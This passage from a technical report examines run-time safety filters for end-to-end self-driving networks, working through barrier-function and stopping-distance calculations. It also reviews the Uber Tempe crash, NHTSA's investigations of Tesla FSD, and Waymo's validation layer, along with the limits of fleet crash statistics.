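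The paper does not count false interventions, but the losses on familiar routes give an indication of them. TFv6 already completed 99% of the Bench2Drive routes, so the guard had little to correct, and the success rate fell by more than four points when it was added. A guard that intervenes more often than necessary can easily do more harm than good when the network already drives well.

The gain on the changed routes is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard and those with it come from the paper's own runs, so differences between the runs may account for some of the gain. The guard cannot propose a new path. When TFv6 planned to drive into the oncoming lane, no command satisfied the rules, so the guard stopped the car, which then ran out of time.

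### Barrier-function filters

The guard calculates a separate limit for each danger. A barrier-function filter instead uses a model of the car's motion to predict how a command would change its safety margin. The margin h is positive when the car is safe, for example the number of metres between its bumper and a truck. At each step, the filter solves

minimise |u − u_net|²
subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)
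and to the limits of the brakes and steering

where u_net is the network's command and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the margin the car may use up in one step. With a margin of 10 metres, γ = 0.1 allows a loss of 1 metre and γ = 0.5 a loss of 5 metres. If the margin starts above zero and the problem has a solution at every step, the margin never becomes negative.

The problem does not always have a solution. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with ten time steps per second and γ = 0.5. When the truck is 2.5 metres away, the filter allows the gap to shrink by 1.25 metres in the next step. The car covers only 1 metre, so the filter does not intervene. The gap is then 1.5 metres, and the filter allows it to shrink by 0.75 metres, but even braking at 6 m/s² would shrink it by 0.97 metres. No command satisfies the condition, and the car hits the truck.

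The remedy is to define the margin through a fallback manoeuvre. The filter predicts what would happen if the car braked to a standstill and sets h to the smallest gap along the way. It allows a command only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. At 10 metres per second, braking at 6 m/s² takes 8.3 metres, so the margin reaches zero while the truck is still 8.3 metres away.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) compared both types of filter in simulation. The researchers deliberately chose learned policies that often caused collisions, and used them to drive up to 16 vehicles through a roundabout or a junction. They tested each filter in 60 one-minute runs.

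| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee failed | Switches to the fallback per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| Five filters that check one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 each | – |
| Fallback with a fixed prediction time | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Their own filter, BH-CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

When vehicles used a one-step filter, every collision followed a step at which the filter's problem had no solution. Model predictive shielding also prevented all collisions, but it replaces any command that fails its check with the full fallback, so it braked hard about twenty times as often as BH-CBF. Filtering raised the rate at which vehicles reached their destinations from 0.87 to 1.20 per second, because fewer collisions interrupted their journeys.

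Xu and colleagues also compared a training penalty with a run-time filter based on the same margin. With only the penalty, the policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map they had trained on and 0.59 times per kilometre on the other map. With the filter, even the deliberately unsafe policies did not collide on either map. This is the clearest experimental support for the argument that a training penalty may fail in new surroundings where a run-time check still works.

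Training can also reduce how often the filter intervenes. Xu and colleagues trained the unsafe policies further with the filter on and penalised them whenever it changed a command. The filter then changed 6.1% of commands, down from 13.7%. With the filter off, the policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre, down from 0.89.

In another test, filtered policies replaced all 1,264 human drivers in recordings of a real roundabout. There were no collisions, and the median journey time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, but the ride was much less smooth. The recordings contained no pedestrians, and all vehicles shared their exact positions and routes, so none had to detect another with a camera.

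### When the filter's model is wrong

In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested what happens when a safety filter's assumption about friction is wrong. In their simulations, a network steered small racing cars using lidar scans. As a fallback, the filter considers braking while steering straight ahead, fully left or fully right. Its model assumes a friction coefficient of 1.05, typical of a very grippy surface. In half the tests, the actual value was 0.6, which lengthens the braking distance by 75%.

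| Filter | Crashes in 60 laps, friction as assumed | Lap time (s) | Crashes in 60 laps, low friction | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | – |
| Cautious (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Variable γ | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

When the model was correct, both fixed settings prevented every crash, though the cautious one added a second per lap. With low friction, neither setting was guaranteed to prevent crashes, but the cautious filter's wider margin was enough to do so. The variable filter, which becomes more cautious when the lidar scan is unfamiliar, was faster than the cautious filter and equally safe. This was partly a coincidence of the test, because the system's confidence fell at sharp corners, which had an unfamiliar shape and are also where low friction matters most. The system cannot measure friction, so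 on a familiar bend covered in ice its confidence might stay high and the filter would not become more cautious.

Filters can also interfere with a good plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that they evaluate a network's command only by what would happen if the fallback began next. If the network plans to steer around the truck when braking could no longer stop the car in time, a filter whose only fallback is braking will reject the plan, even though steering would have been safe. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) list further side effects in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, including vehicles that circle repeatedly or stop where they should not.

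### What each guarantee assumes

UniAD's correction and DriveVer guarantee nothing. The other checks offer the following assurances under specific assumptions:

| Check | What it ensures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSafer's choice of plan | The chosen plan has the best safety score among the candidates | For the plan to be safe: a safe candidate exists, and the forecasts, map and position are accurate |
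| Guard's obstacle rule | The car can stop before an obstacle on its planned path | The sensors report the obstacle's distance and speed correctly; the brakes work as strongly and quickly as assumed; a vehicle ahead does not brake harder than assumed |
| One-step barrier filter | The margin stays at or above zero | The car starts safe and moves as the model predicts; a permitted command exists at every step |
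| BH-CBF | Every vehicle can always brake to a standstill without a collision | All vehicles start safe, move as predicted, cooperate, and share exact positions and routes without delay |
| Racing filter | The car does not hit the track boundary | The lidar scan shows the boundary correctly, and friction is as modelled |

BH-CBF's guarantee covers only the moments when it computes a command, which it did ten times a second in these tests. Guan and colleagues still list run-time safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving.

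### A hard check with a wrong distance

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second. Its brakes act after 0.5 seconds and slow it by 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

10 · 0.5 + 10² / (2 · 6) = 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 metres

A hard check makes the car brake whenever an obstacle on its path is closer than that. The detector reports a stopped truck 16 metres away, so the plan passes. The truck is really 12 metres away. Even if the car starts to brake at this moment, it covers 5 metres during the delay and has only 7 metres left. Its speed on impact is

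√(10² − 2 · 6 · 7) = √16 = 4 metres per second

This is the best case after the error. If the car waits for the check and the detector keeps overestimating the distance by 4 metres, braking begins when the truck is 9.3 metres away, and the car hits it at 6.9 metres per second.

In both cases, the software applies the rule correctly, but to a wrong distance.

### Remedies and their costs

**Independent sensing** can reveal an obstacle that the network has missed. The guard on TFv6 has a radar channel that responds to any solid object on the planned path, whether or not the cameras have identified it. In one test, this channel stopped the car in front of a painted wall that TFv6 had treated as open road. The channel does not depend on the learned detector, but it uses the same radar sensor as TFv6.

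Suppose the cameras and the radar each miss one truck in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss one truck in 10,000. If a tenth of the cameras' misses coincide with a radar miss, for example in heavy rain, both miss one truck in 1,000. Extra sensors also add false alarms when any sensor can trigger the brakes, because the car then brakes for each sensor's false detections.

**Error margins** cover mistakes up to a chosen size. To allow for a 4-metre error in the example, the check would have to require a reported distance of at least 17.3 metres. The car would then brake 4 metres earlier than necessary whenever the detector is right. If the detector underestimated the distance by 4 metres, the car would brake for a truck 21.3 metres away.

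The original RSS formula already includes one margin, for possible acceleration by the car during the delay. With acceleration of up to 3 m/s², the required distance in the example rises from 13.3 to 16.4 metres, so a truck reported at 16 metres would trigger the brakes. With the same 4-metre error, the car would still hit the truck, but at about 3.4 metres per second instead of 6.9. The margin is meant to cover the car's own motion, so any protection it gives against sensor errors is incidental.

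**Uncertainty bounds** adjust the margin to each detection. If the detector also estimates its typical error σ, the check can require

reported distance − 2σ ≥ stopping distance

For the truck reported at 16 metres, σ = 1 gives a bound of 14 metres, and the plan passes. With σ = 2, the bound is 12 metres, and the car brakes. If the errors follow a normal distribution and σ is correct, the truck is closer than the bound in about 2% of cases. The assurance is therefore only probabilistic, and it depends on σ, a second estimate that can also be wrong. If the detector reports σ = 0.5 for the misplaced truck, the plan passes. The check also cannot cover a truck that the detector has missed, because that truck has no σ.

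**A fallback manoeuvre** takes over when no available command passes the check. Braking to a standstill is the simplest, but it does not suit every situation, as the frontal scenarios of NeuroNCAP showed. When TFv6 headed into the oncoming lane, stopping only delayed the car in the simulator, but on a real road it could lead to a head-on collision. Pulling over is often safer, but the car then has to check that the roadside is clear, which again depends on perception. A fallback that must work after the cameras or the main computer fail needs separate sensors, computing hardware and power.

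## What crashes and deployed designs show

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when she was about 107 metres away. Braking at only 2 m/s² from that moment would have stopped the car in time, but it never slowed down for her.

Uber's system was modular. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what each module produced.

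| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast path | Response to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
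| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert and plan for a gradual slowdown |

### From a wrong label to a wrong plan

The software forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

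The woman was walking across the road throughout, but most of the forecasts predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane. Neither path crossed the car's, so these forecasts did not trigger braking. Even labeling her correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, and it could forecast such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough to measure the movement.

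A second design choice affected the last 1.2 seconds. Because Uber was worried about sudden stops for false alarms, the software suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing braking faster than 5 m/s³. After that, it braked hard only if this would prevent the crash completely. By the time the software recognised the emergency, a crash was unavoidable within the braking limits, so it never braked hard.

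Both the suppression and the limit on how quickly braking could increase affected the impact speed. At 5 m/s³, a car needs 1.4 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7 m/s². In 1.2 seconds, it loses only ½ · 5 · 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 13 km/h. Without the suppression, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 56 km/h instead of 63. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which by a similar estimate would have lowered the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

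The car, a Volvo, also had a separate run-time check, its built-in automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled this whenever its own system was driving. It did so because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, later recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

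After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking switched on, stopped suppressing its own system's braking, and changed its software to retain an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified. It then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said the software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The new version also had other changes, so this result does not show how much each correction contributed.

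The NTSB named the human operator, not the software, as the probable cause. She was watching a video on her phone and would otherwise have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor supervision of operators.

The crash is still strong evidence that explicit interfaces can pass errors on. The woman was in the sensor data throughout, but an unstable label led to a wrong forecast, which led to a wrong plan. The same interfaces allowed investigators to find the fault by reading the class, the forecast and the planned action at each moment. Uber's engineers could then change the rule that discarded the earlier positions. A similar log from a jointly trained stack would be less conclusive, because its planner may not rely on boxes and forecasts alone.

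### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Tesla describes Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most advanced driver-assistance system, as end-to-end. A human driver must supervise it at all times. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has opened two large investigations into FSD, one on poor visibility and one on traffic violations.

The first investigation began in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Tesla's FSD uses only cameras, and the company has separate software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD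 had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the visibility software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so the true number may be higher.

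In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The latest public step is a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), with a deadline of 12 August. Among other things, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train the visibility software, how often the software misses poor visibility, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

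Tesla's visibility software checks the quality of the camera images at run time, but it does not check the plan. It relies on the same cameras as the planner, so glare that hides a vehicle can affect both. If the software misses the glare, the driver gets no warning, and the car may continue towards a vehicle that FSD has not detected.

One would expect this pattern when a perception error reaches the plan, but NHTSA's findings do not establish what happened inside the network. The images may have contained too little information for any planner to act on, or the planner may have failed to use a trace of the vehicle that remained in the features, as can happen in UniAD. Investigators would need access to the network's internal features to tell which happened.

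It is also unclear how many of the crashes involved an end-to-end network. The investigation covers every version of FSD, and Tesla released its end-to-end version to ordinary customers only in 2024. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, so it probably involved an older design.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

The second investigation concerns traffic violations. When it began in October 2025, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. The table gives the number of reports for each type of violation. Some reports allege more than one type, so the rows overlap.

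| Alleged violation | Driver complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or a road in the wrong direction | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Using the wrong lane at a junction | 6 | 4 | 1 |

NHTSA had 62 complaints by December 2025, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). A year later, it had not announced a recall, closed the case or moved it to the next stage.

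Some of these incidents may involve perception errors. Some drivers complained that the car displayed the wrong state of a traffic light or failed to detect the light. In other incidents, the car stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. The car's movement looks the same whether FSD registered the red light and then ignored it, mistook another lane's green light for its own, or stopped for some other reason.

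Several incidents occurred at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Repeated failures in one place suggest a cause related to the junction, such as the position of its lights or an error in the map. The fix does not show whether the same weakness remains elsewhere.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for information that would help distinguish these explanations. For each crash, it requested a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes what FSD perceived, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what FSD planned to do. This would show whether FSD misread a light or failed to act on a correct reading. However, Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, in which case the public receives only a redacted version.

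NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis, which drive with an automated system, speed in active school zones. The agency opened a file in October 2026 to decide whether to grant it. In that file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), NHTSA estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, it would not prove that the cars lack a run-time speed limit, because such a limit also fails if the system does not recognise that a school zone is active.

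### What "engaged" means in a crash report

Crash reports often record that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but this does not mean the system caused the crash. In its visibility investigation, NHTSA includes a crash if FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds before the crash began. This window is sensible because a system can create a danger and then hand control back to the driver, but it also includes crashes in which the driver made the decisive mistake.

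In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that the car had apparently been using driver assistance. The NTSB then found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

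Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the additional deaths in partly redacted federal records. Without the vehicle logs, we cannot tell whether perception, the planner or the driver was at fault in these more recent crashes.

### Separate checks in deployed systems

Waymo's taxis have no human driver to correct a bad plan. Waymo explained in 2025 that the planner in each car is a smaller network that learns from a larger one. A separate validation layer monitors the planner's paths. In August 2026, Waymo called this layer independent and "non-negotiable" for safely expanding its driverless service. It argued that it is hard to understand how a network that converts pixels directly into steering commands reaches its decisions. Waymo's Thirumalai also told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

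These design descriptions do not measure how much safety the layer adds. The benefit depends partly on whether "independent" covers the sensors as well as the software. Waymo's validator is also AI-based, so it may have gaps in its own training. DriveVer, another learned check, slightly lowered some safety scores on NAVSIM.

Researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, developed a more explicit approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model behind the braking rule in TFv6's guard. Anyone who knows the true positions and speeds can calculate whether a car is keeping the required distance. A learned validator cannot be checked this way, though it may recognise dangers that the formula leaves out.

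Engineers can test a separate safety check directly. In Euro NCAP tests, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of emergency braking as Uber's car avoided a crossing adult pedestrian at speeds of up to 60 km/h. Uber's car was travelling at about 72 km/h when it detected the woman, so this test alone does not show that the braking would have saved her. It does measure what the braking system can do, regardless of which planner controls the car. Engineers could test a validation layer in a similar way, by giving it a fixed set of dangerous and safe plans and counting how many of each it rejects.

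### Why fleet crash rates do not isolate the planner

A fleet's crash rate combines the performance of the planner and the check. In simplified form,

crash rate = d · (1 − c) + f

Here d is the rate of plans that would cause a crash if not stopped, c is the share of those plans that the check stops, and f is the rate of crashes that the check itself causes, for example by braking for no reason.

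Suppose f is zero. A planner that produces 10 such plans per million miles, with a check that stops 90% of them, has one crash per million miles. So does a planner that produces 2 with a check that stops half, and so does a planner that produces 1 with no check. We cannot distinguish these systems by crash rate alone.

With FSD, the human driver is another safeguard. If drivers prevent a share h of the remaining crashes, the first term becomes d · (1 − c) · (1 − h). But h may also change as the planner improves, since research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. Suppose there is no automatic check, and a better planner reduces d from 100 to 20 per million miles. If drivers become less attentive and h falls from 99% to 95%, the crash rate stays at one per million miles.

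Comparisons between fleets have further problems. To calculate a crash rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million Teslas, we would need to know how far the cars drove with FSD in fog, dust or glare. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility. Tesla drivers also choose when to use FSD, and may switch it off on roads they consider difficult, while Waymo chooses where its taxis operate.

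Uber's crash record before Tempe gave no sign of a fault in how its system forecast pedestrians' paths, which shows how little a crash count can reveal. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit Uber's car in 33 of them. Uber's car was the striking vehicle in only two, hitting a bent bollard and a parked car, and a human was steering in the second.

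The fleet had made about 50,000 trips on the route where the woman died. Even if the cars had driven themselves on every trip without hitting a pedestrian, the 3/n rule would have excluded only pedestrian crash rates above about one in 17,000 trips.

Larger fleets reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios. If a type of crash had never occurred in that distance, the same rule would give an upper limit on its rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles. The software also changes over that many miles, so the newest version has driven only some of them.

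To measure the planner's performance separately from the check's, a company would need to record every plan that the check rejected or changed. It could then simulate what would have happened if the car had followed the original plan. This would give estimates of d and c, and simulating the check's unnecessary interventions would help estimate f. The estimates would depend on how realistically the simulator's other road users reacted and whether the check's sensors had recorded the danger.
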